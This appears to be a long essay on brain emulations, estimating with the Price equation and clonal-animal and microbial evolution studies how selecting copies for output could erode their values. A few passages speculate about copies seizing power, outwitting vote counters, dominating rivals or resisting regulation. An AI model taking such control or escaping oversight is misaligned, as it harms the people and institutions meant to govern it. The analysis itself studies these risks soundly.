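In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design with 177 leaders at another European university. Leaders with more options again acted more selfishly. Having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, but there was only suggestive evidence that this in turn made them more selfish.

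The wider literature is much less consistent. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results on whether power makes people more or less helpful, generous or cooperative. On average, helpfulness fell by 0.10 standard deviations when experimenters gave people an actual position of power (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.15), and by 0.03 when people only remembered having power. Neither average is distinguishable from zero, and single results ranged from a fall of 2.2 to a rise of 1.9.

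Whether others could see the act seemed to matter more. Power raised helpfulness by 0.75 when they could and lowered it by 0.37 when they couldn't, although the confidence interval for the second figure just includes zero. That would fit the idea that powerful people still care about their reputations. However, only ten results involved visible acts, and four of those appear to come from two experiments that were each counted twice, once as a thesis and once as an article. Some rows in the data also list a negative effect with a positive confidence interval, so all these averages need some caution.

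Many studies in this field ask people to remember having power, and at least one finding from that method has replicated poorly. An earlier study found that people who felt powerful played better golf and darts, but *Direct and conceptual replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found little or no effect. Pooled with the original data, the improvement was 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that started barely above zero. The result concerns motor skill, so it doesn't count directly against the claim that power corrupts, but it is a reason to rely more on experiments with real money and real control, such as the Swiss ones.

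Even those experiments differ greatly from giving a copied mind a city to run. The leaders were students in their early twenties who controlled at most three people's pay for part of a day. They could not use their winnings to get more power, change the rules or stop the experimenters from ending the game. A copy might be able to do all three. On the other hand, the students were anonymous and had no professional duty to their followers, whereas the engineer has spent years being responsible for other people's safety. The experiments make it reasonable to expect that many decent people will take more for themselves when they can gain more by it, but we can't use them to estimate how many would seize control of a hospital system.

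### Copies that check one another

A reader of Wyeth's essay objected that some people would be dangerous even if copied flawlessly, citing a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on others, and people with strict principles who would happily force everyone else to live by them. Wyeth replied that the plan was to emulate more than ten different people, and eventually perhaps everyone, and that if some turned out to be evil, the others would band together and enforce norms, "exactly like we do now".

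The emulations do have to come from different people. A thousand copies of the engineer would be poor judges of one another, because they would share her blind spots and might all give in to the same temptation. Emulations of ten different people are less likely to fail together, but more likely to include somebody bad. If each person has a 5% chance of abusing great power, a single emulation has a 95% chance of being safe, while a group of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one abuser. The group is still the better choice if the other members can stop an abuser, but it is much worse if any one member could overpower the rest.

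Wyeth's reply depends on the copies staying roughly equal. Dearnaley thinks they wouldn't, because uploads would compete to improve themselves, and whoever improved fastest could dominate the others, even those already far more intelligent than any human. Dearnaley favours making all copies of one person share a single vote, which would stop the engineer from winning elections by copying herself but wouldn't stop an upload intelligent enough to outwit the people counting the votes.

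Dearnaley proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest digital copy. This system would have to exist before anyone ran greatly enhanced copies, so people couldn't rely on those copies to solve AI alignment.

Another reader worried about people who own private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them. Democratic governments have a reason to protect ordinary people, who could in principle overthrow them, but emulations locked in a private server room would have no such power. Wyeth answered that nobody can predict such a society in detail, and that early emulations could help shape its laws and culture while there was still time. This answer depends heavily on who the early emulations are.

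A company could also get ahead by building minds unlike human ones, which might have a working memory of a million items. A rival that ran only faithful copies would struggle to compete. Wyeth suggests that regulators could ban reckless modifications, or that emulations could find safe ways to improve themselves. The ban would have to work before the modified minds were strong enough to resist it.

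### The first volunteers

The engineer might never volunteer, because early scans will probably destroy the brain and may fail to produce a working copy. A careful person with a daughter at home has good reasons to let somebody else go first. The people who do go first will tend to be more comfortable with risk, unless they are already dying.

Some people may also want to make their copies smarter by changing the emulated brain at random, testing the results and building on whatever worked. Most random changes to a working brain make it worse, so this would create many confused or suffering copies for each improved one. Anyone horrified by that would refuse, so only people who could accept doing this to versions of themselves would go ahead. They may be the wrong people to trust to keep a mind's values stable as its abilities grow. Selection would therefore begin before the first copy ran,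 and before employers chose among copies.

There is a little evidence on who likes the idea of uploading. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to judge a story in which a scientist moves his mind into a computer and his body collapses. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to be calculating and manipulative, approved somewhat more. The correlation was 0.18, or about 3% of the variation in approval. They had predicted a link with psychopathy, but it was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. The researchers examined Machiavellianism only afterwards, so that finding needs to be repeated with new people.

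The survey also measured moral approval of a fictional scientist, and people can approve of something without wanting to do it themselves. But suppose approval did predict volunteering, and the first volunteers came from the most approving 1% of the population. If approval has a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism and scores follow a bell curve, these volunteers would average about half a standard deviation above the mean on Machiavellianism. The typical volunteer would be more manipulative than about two thirds of people, which is a noticeable but moderate difference.

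Some factors, however, could make the first uploads more trustworthy. People keen on uploading today seem unusually likely to worry about AI safety, though that may change once the technology exists and attracts a wider public. Developers could start with the preserved brains of people who had already died, so nobody would have to risk their life. Screening volunteers could also help, unless a less careful competitor accepted the people turned away. Wyeth would choose the first few batches for their ability to think well about philosophy, so that an early mistake about values didn't become permanent. One reader pointed out that this would select many atheists, and that much of humanity would object to being represented by them.

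## How copies come to differ and how selection moves their average values

Selection can change a group only if its members differ, and the change lasts only if copying passes the differences on. A company that copies one person a thousand times starts with a thousand identical minds. If it deleted 990 of them at that point and replaced them with copies of the other ten, it would have the same thousand minds again.

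A program that gets the same inputs and the same random numbers does the same thing every time. A thousand copies of an engineer run this way would all check the same weld, and the company would have no reason to pay for more than one. To make the others useful, it has to give them different jobs and clients. They then have different experiences and begin to turn into different people. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen, but experiments on cloned animals and studies of human twins provide some clues.

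### Identical animals

The Amazon molly is a small fish whose young are all clones of their mother. The young need no care, so researchers can move each one into its own tank on the day it is born. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) raised some fish alone from birth and others with siblings for the first one or four weeks. They expected the fish to turn out much alike. At seven weeks, they put each of 94 fish into a round arena four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes each time.

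Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in how far the cloned fish swam, even among those that had lived alone. The rest came from the same fish swimming further on some days than on others. Fish that had grown up with siblings differed from each other no more than isolated fish did. The clones also varied about as much as genetically diverse fish of a parent species had in a similar test.

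Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 clonal fish every three seconds during the day for their first ten weeks to find out when differences between clones begin (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*). On the first day, lasting differences between individuals already accounted for 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. The gap in speed between fast and slow fish then widened, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth.

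*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) followed 107 mollies for four weeks and found much smaller differences at the start. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for less than 20% of the variation in swimming speed until after the third week. After four weeks, they accounted for more than 50% of the variation in time spent near a shelter. Which mother a fish had accounted for about 66% of the variation in speed, although the mothers came from the same clonal line and their own speed did not predict their offspring's. The 2022 experiment had found no effect of the mother.

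The experiments gave conflicting results for the first day, but each showed differences growing over time, and that growth is more relevant to copied minds. Each molly's brain developed separately, and accidents during development may explain why some fish were faster from birth. The engineer's brain developed only once, and all thousand copies would come from a scan of it, so they should start out far more alike than the fish did.

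Laskowski and colleagues think feedback may drive the later divergence. The same feedback could easily occur among copies working in an office. If a manager assigns one copy a safety review in its first week, it becomes the copy with experience of them, so the manager gives it the next one too. After a year it has read hundreds of accident reports, while another copy has spent the year persuading clients to order more steel.

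In Gallagher and colleagues' experiment, fish living in water that carried a predator's scent swam more slowly and stayed nearer to shelter than the other fish, but they differed from one another just as much as the other fish did. Pressure that every copy shares might likewise change the whole group without making the copies more alike.

Mice also become different from one another when they share a home. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical mice in an enriched enclosure for three months and compared them with 40 in standard cages. The mice in the enriched enclosure differed more from one another in some traits than the caged mice did. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which the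 mice that explored more also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.

### Twins, and how much adults change

For personality and values, the nearest human evidence comes from identical twins. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2024) describes a 1976 study of 850 sets of twins, in which genes accounted for about 40% of the variation in personality. The environment accounted for at least half, but growing up in the same family did almost nothing to make twins alike. Later twin studies put the genetic share at 40–60% for the five main personality traits (Power and Pluess, 2015, *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits*).

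Researchers have spent thirty years looking for the events that make twins differ, mostly in mental health problems, and the events they can measure explain only 1–2% of the variation. Plomin suspects that much of the rest is random noise inside the developing body and brain. If so, a company could give all its copies the same training and still be unable to predict which would change.

Values follow a similar pattern. For *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations* (2016), Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath asked 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, and their parents, what mattered to them. Influences that family members do not share were the largest source of differences. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of twin studies, reports that such influences affect every value. Where the studies found a significant genetic effect, genes accounted for 24.5%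 to 85.7% of the variation. In *Born to Fear the Machine?*, identical twins were not significantly more alike than fraternal twins on care, fairness and loyalty, but they were on purity and respect for authority.

If unshared influences account for half the variation in a value, identical twins differ from each other about 70% as much as two strangers do. This figure overstates how far copies would diverge in their first few years, because it includes measurement error and because twins have been separate people since before birth, whereas the engineer's copies would all remember the same forty years.

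How much adults change over a few years is a better guide. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, asking them to pick the most and least important values from short lists. Their answers at the two times correlated at 0.55 on average for values, compared with 0.75 for personality traits. Most values were more stable in people who ranked them highly, but caring for others, which had a correlation of 0.51, was not.

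These figures allow a rough estimate of how far copies might diverge in a month. Some of the instability is noise in the survey. If people who repeated the survey within days would have given answers that correlated at 0.7, which is a guess, then the correlation for the underlying values is 0.55 divided by 0.7, or 0.79. After two years, people who started out the same would then have a spread of about 0.6 of the normal human standard deviation. If change accumulates in random steps, the spread after one month would be about 0.13 of that standard deviation. Treating all the instability as real change raises this only to 0.17.

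Copies in similar jobs would probably diverge more slowly than Australians with separate lives. Copies that ran faster than people would fit more experience into a month and diverge more quickly. At two and a half times human speed, the estimate rises from 0.13 to about 0.2, or a fifth of the normal human spread.

### Copying passes on experience

Children are not born with the strength or knowledge their parents acquired during life. Animals do pass on some of what they acquire, and *The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* considers chemical marks on genes, learned behaviour and symbols as possible channels alongside genes. But offspring still have to grow a new brain and learn most things for themselves.

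When a running emulation is copied, the copy inherits every change that learning has made to the original's simulated synapses, because the saved state includes them. Suppose copy 412 has a terrible February and becomes wary of clients. If the company makes a hundred copies of it on 1 March, all hundred will remember February and be wary of clients. Any lasting effect of experience on a copied mind is therefore heritable, meaning that it passes to the next round when that copy becomes a template, whereas heritable differences between biological clones usually require something like a mutation.

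This gives selection much more variation to act on. A population of bacteria may have to wait for a useful mutation, whereas a thousand office workers will differ in dozens of ways by the end of their first month. Some of these differences will fade, as a bad mood does, but the rest will carry over.

The same is true of an imitation model if the company keeps training it on its own work and then copies the trained model. If the company instead trains a fresh model on the best copies' output, the new model inherits only what shows in that output. It might not inherit a copy's private dislike of its clients, but it would inherit the copy's habit of skipping checks. If the company starts every month from the original scan, the new copies inherit none of the earlier copies' changes.

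### The Price equation

George Price, who published the equation that now carries his name in the early 1970s, wanted a mathematics of selection in general, not just of genes. It therefore works for copied engineers as well as for fish. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

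Let *z* be a copy's scruple at the end of a month, measured on some numerical scale, and let *w* be the number of copies the company makes from it for the next round. A bar means an average over all the copies. The left-hand side is the change in average scruple from the end of one month to the end of the next.

The first term on the right is the effect of selection. The covariance is positive if the copies with more successors tend to have more scruple, and negative if they tend to have less. If the company keeps some copies, deletes the others and makes the same number of successors from each one it keeps, the term equals the average scruple of the copies it keeps minus the average scruple of all the copies.

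The second term covers everything else. Δ*z* is the difference between a copy's scruple and the average scruple of its successors a month later, and E means an average over the copies. Each copy counts in proportion to its number of successors. An earlier article in the same series, *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), points out that a parent with few offspring adds little to this term. A copy that the company deletes adds nothing because it has no successors.

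For example, four copies have scruple scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4, which average 7. The company deletes the first two and makes two successors from each of the others. The copies it kept average 5, so the first term is −2. Over the next month, a demanding client lowers every successor's score by half a point, so the second term is −0.5. The successors now score 5.5, 5.5, 3.5 and 3.5, which average 4.5, 2.5 below the original average.

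The equation also shows why it matters that copies inherit experience. Suppose the blacksmiths with the strongest arms had the most children. The first term would be positive for arm strength, but the children would be born with ordinary arms, so the second term would cancel it. An exact copy starts with everything the original had acquired, so the second term measures only how another month of work changes the copy.

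Ageing is an example of the second term acting alone, because people's values change as they get older without anyone selecting among them. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed a survey that followed 19,566 Germans for up to 26 years, and a smaller survey of peace activists. As people aged, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and status. All the values studied kept changing up to about the age of 40. Copies of a young engineer might drift the same way, although some of what changes people at that age, such as becoming a parent, would not happen to software.

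Critics of the equation, including the biologist Martin Nowak, call it a mathematical tautology, like the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you win by scoring one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, but finds it useful because it separates selection from other causes of change. The company likewise decides separately which copies to keep and how to treat the ones it has.

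The critics are right that the equation can't predict the next twenty rounds by itself. As *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains, the equation gives the change in an average over one round, but the change in the next round depends on how the whole population is distributed. Predicting further ahead requires assumptions about how the copies will differ in each round.

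### How far one round moves a value

The company ranks its copies on output and may never measure how scrupulous they are. This trait can still change, because it may vary with output. Breeders call this a correlated response. For example, if cows that give more milk also tend to be more nervous, a farmer who breeds only for milk will end up with a more nervous herd. The first term of the Price equation gives the size of the effect.

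Suppose output scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the company keeps the best 10% of copies. Those copies will average 17.55 points above the mean, or 1.755 standard deviations. The distance in standard deviations is the selection intensity, *i*, and on a bell curve it depends almost entirely on the fraction kept.

Some of that lead is luck. If half the variance in scores comes from heritable differences, such as skill and diligence, and half from luck, such as easy jobs, the successors will keep only half the lead, or about 8.8 points. The heritable differences alone have a standard deviation of 7.07 points, which is 10 times the square root of one half. The successors are therefore ahead by 1.24 heritable standard deviations, or *iH*, where *H* is the square root of the heritable fraction of the variance in scores.

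Now let *s* be the standard deviation of the heritable differences in scruple, and let *r* be the correlation between scruple and the heritable part of output. A copy that is one standard deviation ahead in heritable output will on average differ in scruple by *r* times *s*. The change in average scruple per round is therefore:

$$\Delta\bar z = i \times r \times H \times s$$

Luck slows the change in the engineer's values less than one might expect, because *H* is the square root of the heritable fraction of output. If that fraction fell tenfold, from 50% to 5%, the change per round would still be about a third of its former size.

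### Keeping the best hundred

Suppose that the more productive copies are very slightly less scrupulous, with *r* at −0.1. Whether competition would really favour the less scrupulous is a separate question. If the company keeps the best 100 of its 1,000 copies and half the variance in output is heritable, then scruple changes each round by:

$$1.755 \times (-0.1) \times 0.707 \times s = -0.124\,s$$

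After 20 rounds, average scruple has fallen by about 2.5*s*, if new differences keep restoring the spread. If *s* is a fifth of a human standard deviation, the fall is half a standard deviation. An engineer who began as more scrupulous than 90% of people would have successors who were, on average, more scrupulous than about 78%. Many colleagues would still call these successors careful, but they became less scrupulous in under two years without anyone intending it.

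It would also be hard to detect early. In this example, the correlation between a copy's score and its scruple is only −0.07, because luck weakens the underlying −0.1, so scruple accounts for just half a percent of the variation in scores. Even with a perfect test of scruple, a correlation measured on 1,000 copies has a standard error of about 0.03, so one month's results would barely distinguish −0.07 from zero.

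Chance matters little here. The average scrupulousness of the hundred templates is typically only a tenth of *s* above or below what the formula predicts. Over 20 rounds, these errors add up to about 0.45*s*, compared with the 2.5*s* due to selection.

### Starting again from the single best copy

A company might keep only its top performer and make all thousand new copies from that one. Biologists call it a bottleneck when one or a few individuals give rise to a whole new population. The best of 1,000 copies will be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average in output. With the other numbers unchanged, selection lowers scruple by 0.229*s* per round, almost twice as much as before.

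The effect of chance grows far more. The company picks the winner for its output, which is almost unrelated to its scruple, so the winner's scruple is close to a random draw from the thousand copies. It will typically be about one *s* above or below the average. Every copy in the next round starts from that level, and choosing the next winner adds another random step. This is random drift, the part of value drift that comes from chance and not from selection.

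In the first round, then, chance moves scruple about four times as far as selection does. But random steps partly cancel, because some go up and others go down, so after *n* rounds they have typically moved scruple by *s* times the square root of *n*. The steps due to selection all go the same way and add up to 0.229*s* times *n*. The two are equal when

$$0.229\,n = \sqrt{n}, \qquad n = \frac{1}{0.229^2} \approx 19$$

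By round 19, the expected fall in scruple and the standard deviation of the random change are each about 4.4*s*. If *s* is a fifth of the human standard deviation, that is almost nine tenths of a human standard deviation. The probability that scruple has fallen is 59% after one round, 84% after 19 rounds, and more than 99% after ten years of monthly rounds. If ten companies did this separately with the same scan, one or two of them would probably have copies more scrupulous than the engineer after 19 rounds, and those companies might attribute this chance result to their own work.

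The next table uses the same assumptions for four pruning rules and shows the effects after 20 rounds, in human standard deviations.

| Copies kept out of 1,000 | Selection intensity | Fall in scruple due to selection | Typical change due to chance, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Keeping one copy as a template instead of a hundred nearly doubles the effect of selection but multiplies the effect of chance by ten. A company that wanted predictable workers would therefore have a good reason to keep more templates, even if it didn't care about the workers' values.

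### Where the formula could go wrong

For the company that keeps ten copies a month, the formula predicts that scruple would fall by 4.5 human standard deviations in ten years, from the human average to a level that only about three people in a million fall below. This prediction is unreliable so far out because the formula holds *s*, *r* and *H* constant, and ten years of selection would probably change all of them. For instance, once every copy skips the optional checks, skipping them no longer gives any copy an advantage, and *r* for that habit falls to zero. If scruple fell far enough to cause mistakes that clients notice, *r* might turn positive.

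The spread, *s*, could also change. If the company makes all its new copies from one copy, the old differences disappear and *s* includes only the differences that arise in a month of experience. At human speed, *s* might then be 0.13 of the human spread or less, which would reduce every figure in the last row of the table by at least a third. If the company keeps a hundred copies, old differences remain as new ones arise, so the spread could grow well beyond what one month produces, and scruple would then fall faster than in the example.

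The formula also treats luck as unrelated to how scrupulous a copy is. That is reasonable for cows, because good pasture raises a cow's milk yield without changing the genes her calves inherit. It is less reasonable for copies, whose luck can also change what they pass on. A copy whose clients never ask to see its calculations might finish more work and so be chosen as a template, but it might also come to see checking as a waste of time. Its successors would inherit that lesson even if their own clients were strict. Luck could also have the opposite effect, if a month with pleasant clients left a copy both productive and patient.

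The company could avoid this problem by directly measuring the correlation between the monthly score and lasting scruple and using it in place of *r* times *H*. That would give the right size for the change but wouldn't explain it. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that the equation's terms have a causal meaning only with added assumptions about what causes what. Careless copies might score higher because carelessness saves time, or because certain jobs are quick and also make copies careless. Comparing copies that did the same job would help the company tell which explanation is right, and the remedy depends on the answer. If the jobs are responsible, the company could change how it assigns and scores them.

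Both examples also set the second term of the Price equation to zero, which assumes that a month's work leaves the average copy's scruple unchanged. Selection in the first example lowers scruple by only a fortieth of a human standard deviation per round. If the work itself lowered it by another fortieth each month, the total fall would double, and the company couldn't prevent the part caused by the work by pruning less. The German surveys suggest that experience might instead have the opposite effect, since people there came to care more about others as they got older. But those people were living ordinary lives, without the threat of deletion each month.

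### If productive copies are no less scrupulous

If *r* is zero, selection on output has no average effect on scruple, but scruple still drifts at random. With a hundred templates, the drift is about a tenth of a human standard deviation after 20 rounds. With a single template, it is typically 0.9 standard deviations after 20 rounds and 2.2 after ten years, and it is as likely to raise scruple as to lower it. So a company could badly distort its workers' values while rewarding something unrelated to them.

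If *r* is +0.1, scruple rises by half a human standard deviation in 20 rounds, the reverse of the first example. The copies would become less like the engineer, but most of their clients would welcome the change.

But each of her values has its own *r*, and each round of pruning shifts all the values at once. Careful copies might be kept because their work needs fewer corrections, while copies that still miss the daughter might be pruned because they are distracted in the evenings. A company that tested only for carefulness would see its workers improve every month and miss that they were gradually ceasing to care about the daughter.

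## What selection did to clonal populations of bacteria and yeast

The estimates of how fast the engineer's scruple would fall can't be checked, because nobody has bred copies of a person for ten years. Biologists have bred clones of bacteria for much longer. Bacteria have no values, and none of these experiments measured anything like a value, but they do show what selection can do to a population that starts from one individual, including what happens to traits that nobody is selecting for.

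### Twelve flasks

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. The long-term evolution experiment, or LTEE, is still running and has passed 80,000 generations. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes the routine. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The cells survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor years later and make it compete with its descendants. A company could similarly run an old saved state of the engineer beside the newest copies.

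The company that keeps ten copies out of a thousand and makes a hundred of each also multiplies its survivors a hundredfold. By that measure, one monthly round corresponds to one day in the flasks, and ten years of pruning to about 800 generations. But the cells that go into each fresh flask are a random sample, so a faster-growing strain gains only by making up more of the culture by the end of the day. A strain that grows 10% faster takes about ten days to become a hundred times as common relative to its rivals, whereas a copy that the company picks as a template does so in one round.

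To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain, let the two compete for glucose and divide one growth rate by the other. Average fitness relative to the ancestor, *w*, has roughly followed this formula, where *t* is the number of generations:

$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.095}$$

The formula gives a fitness of 1.17 after 800 generations, 1.37 after 5,000 and 1.72 after 60,000, so about half of the gain comes in the first 5,000. Lenski and colleagues tested it with more than 1,100 new competitions and found that fitness had risen by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The formula, which sets no upper limit on fitness, had predicted 3.9%, and a rival formula with an upper limit had predicted 1.3%.

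The bacteria made their easiest improvements early, but they kept improving. A 2017 analysis of all twelve LTEE populations by Good and colleagues found that selection acted on different genes over time. A company whose copies had all dropped the optional checks and made the easy gains in output should therefore expect them to keep changing, though more slowly, and perhaps in traits that selection had not affected before.

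### Alike on glucose, different on maltose

The twelve populations became more alike by some measures than by others. The table draws on *Repeatability of Evolution*, an overview on the LTEE website; *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review by Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018); and a 2022 study of gene activity by Favate and colleagues.

| Trait | How similar the twelve populations were |
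|---|---|
| Fitness on glucose | Very similar, with small lasting differences |
| Cell size | All larger than the ancestor |
| Gene activity | Very similar after 50,000 generations |
| Genes with mutations | Three genes, out of more than 4,000, known to have changed in all twelve |
| Exact mutations | Almost always different |
| Performance on maltose | At least ten times as variable as on glucose after 2,000 generations |
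| Growth on citrate in air | One population only |

The result for maltose is the most surprising, because a maltose molecule is just two glucose molecules joined together. The bacterial populations had become equally good at using glucose but differed in how well they used maltose, and some later lost the ability to grow on maltose altogether.

I would expect something like this in copied minds too, but that is a judgement about an untested case.

 

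If twelve companies started from the same scan of the engineer and pruned for the same kind of output, their copies might produce almost the same amount of work after a few years. The twelve workforces could still differ widely on tasks that the ranking never covered, such as allocating hospital beds, and comparing their output wouldn't reveal those differences. This part of the comparison doesn't depend on genes, because many different minds can earn the same score, and selection on the score doesn't favor one of them over another.

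The citrate case shows how long a difference can stay hidden. The liquid in the flasks has always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it. Researchers then thawed cells from 16 earlier points in that population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Only cells from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again, so earlier mutations must have made it possible. A line of copies could likewise pass every test for years while unnoticed changes made a new kind of behaviour possible, and good conduct in eleven other lines would be little reassurance about that one.

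### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1995, Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues published an experiment that measured how much adaptation, chance and history each contribute to evolution. According to Blount and colleagues, Travisano's team took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. All 36 populations then spent 1,000 generations on maltose.

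Because each clone founded three populations, the researchers could tell the causes apart:

- If all 36 populations change in the same direction, whatever their founder, they are adapting to maltose.
- If populations with the same founder end up different from one another, the cause is chance, because they share both their ancestry and their environment.
- If the groups of three differ from one another on average, the cause is history, meaning whatever had happened to their founders on glucose.

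The founders differed greatly in their fitness on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants had reached similar levels. Adaptation had removed most of the effect of history, and chance had added little. History and chance had more influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, so the populations kept more of their founders' differences in size and also diverged more at random.

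This suggests that selection generally tends to erase initial differences in traits that matter to success, while differences in traits that matter little persist but drift randomly. In the engineer's case, a company could start with a fast worker or a slow one and end up with copies of about the same speed. If scruple had no effect on the monthly score, copies of a scrupulous person would probably remain more scrupulous than copies of a careless one, apart from random drift. But if scruple lowered the score, how scrupulous the copies were would depend less and less on whom the company had scanned.

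That weakens the hopeful argument, because choosing a trustworthy original would help least with the values under the most pressure. By the same rule, copies of a liar might come to behave honestly if clients rewarded honesty, at least where clients could check.

Later experiments only partly support the rule. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies, of which 14 tested how a population's history affected its later evolution. Several found that fitness converged, but two closely related strains of a virus differed in their capacity to adapt further, and *E. coli* from different host animals adapted to glucose at different rates. Convergence seemed weaker when populations had been apart longer and had lived in more distinct environments. Copies of one engineer that have been apart for a month should therefore converge easily on whatever the company scores, while copies of ten different people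 might keep more of their differences.

Izutsu and Lenski (2022), in another abstract on the LTEE website, compared 72 populations that began with different amounts of variety, some from a single clone and others from mixtures of evolved bacteria. Differences between the founders affected the early generations, but after 500 generations in a new environment the four kinds of population were equally fit. Counted in doublings, 500 generations correspond to about six years of monthly pruning. Starting with copies of many people might therefore greatly affect a company's output in the first few years but have little effect on the level it eventually reached.

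### When winning lineages compete

A useful mutation starts in one cell and usually disappears, because the daily dilution discards 99 cells in every hundred. If the cell's descendants survive the first few dilutions, they begin to spread. Before they can take over, another useful mutation often appears in a different cell. The bacteria in the LTEE don't exchange genes, so the two mutations can't combine in one cell, and the two lineages compete. Biologists call this clonal interference. The lineage with the better mutation may win, but the other can overtake it by acquiring another useful mutation.

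Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, followed 42 mutations in one population through 20,000 generations. Twenty-five eventually took over, and the other 17 died out after becoming common enough to detect. One lineage grew for the first 1,000 generations and then collapsed within the next 500. Another made up the majority by generation 8,000, remained the majority for thousands of generations, and was extinct by generation 15,000.

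That second lineage lasted so long partly because each of the two competing groups did better when it was rare. For example, one group might have lived partly on the other's waste. This balance held for more than 6,000 generations, until the eventual winner had gained enough useful mutations to overcome it.

Biologists had usually treated such cases as exceptions and assumed that a mutation's advantage stayed the same however common the mutation became. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, tested this assumption with beneficial mutations from the early generations of the LTEE. They found that the advantage often depended on how common the mutant was, even in these simple cultures. A copied worker's score could easily depend on the other copies in the same way. The first copy to specialise in accident reports might be very valuable,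 and the four-hundredth nearly useless. Selection could then maintain several kinds of copy at once. The formula for a single round assumes instead that a trait's effect on output stays fixed.

Yeast experiments show the competition in more detail. Levy, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative evolutionary dynamics using high-resolution lineage tracking*, tagged genetically identical yeast with about 500,000 different DNA barcodes. They followed each lineage for about 168 generations by counting its barcodes. They ran the experiment twice from the same stock and detected about 25,000 beneficial mutations in one run.

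For about the first 80 generations, average fitness rose almost identically in both runs. Thousands of lineages with small advantages, mostly 2% to 5%, drove the increase, so chance events in individual lineages averaged out. By generation 112, about a hundred mutations with advantages above 10% were driving it instead. These mutations were rare, and when they became established varied by chance, so the two runs began to differ.

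A company might see the same change from predictable to unpredictable results. In a short trial, its copies would improve through many small adjustments, and a second trial would turn out much the same. Later, the outcome could depend on a few exceptional copies and whatever other traits they happened to have. Two matching trials of a few months each would therefore be poor evidence that two workforces would still match after several years.

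### Changes that spread with a winner

When a lineage outcompetes the others, its whole genome spreads. A mutation with no benefit can take over a population because it is in the same cell as a beneficial one, which biologists call hitchhiking.

Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, sequenced yeast populations at 12 points over 1,000 generations. They found 1,020 mutations that had reached a frequency of about 10%, and 253 of these took over their populations. The mutations often rose and fell in groups, although the genes in a group had unrelated functions. A mutation's chances of success depended on the combined fitness of the mutation and the cell it arose in. A neutral mutation in a very fit cell was as likely to succeed as a strongly beneficial one in an unfit cell if the combined fitness was the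 same.

In one population, three mutations had taken over or were about to do so by generation 545, and the yeast carrying them grew 4.3% faster than the ancestor. To find out which mutations were responsible, the researchers mated evolved yeast with the ancestor and tested 80 offspring, which carried different combinations of the three. Two of the mutations were useful, while the third had no effect and had spread along with them.

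The same thing would happen to copied engineers, probably on a larger scale. Suppose copy 412 devises a checklist that saves it a third of its time, and in the same month comes to despise a junior colleague for unrelated reasons. If it becomes a template, its successors will inherit both the checklist and the contempt. People in the office would see the random drift calculated earlier for companies with few templates as changes like this one.

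Microbes don't always carry many hitchhikers. Tenaillon and colleagues (2016, also on the LTEE website) analysed 264 genomes and concluded that in the *E. coli* populations that had kept their original mutation rate, most mutations that took over were beneficial. But copied minds should carry far more hitchhikers, because each template passes on a whole month's experience, much of it unrelated to output.

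The company might be able to separate the useful changes from the rest. The researchers broke up the winning combination in yeast by mating the cells. Copy 412 could write down its checklist and teach it to a fresh copy of the engineer, who would have the skill without the contempt. Developers of imitation models can also combine the parameters of separately trained models, although the combined model may lose desired skills or keep unwanted traits. Nobody knows whether such merging would work with emulations.

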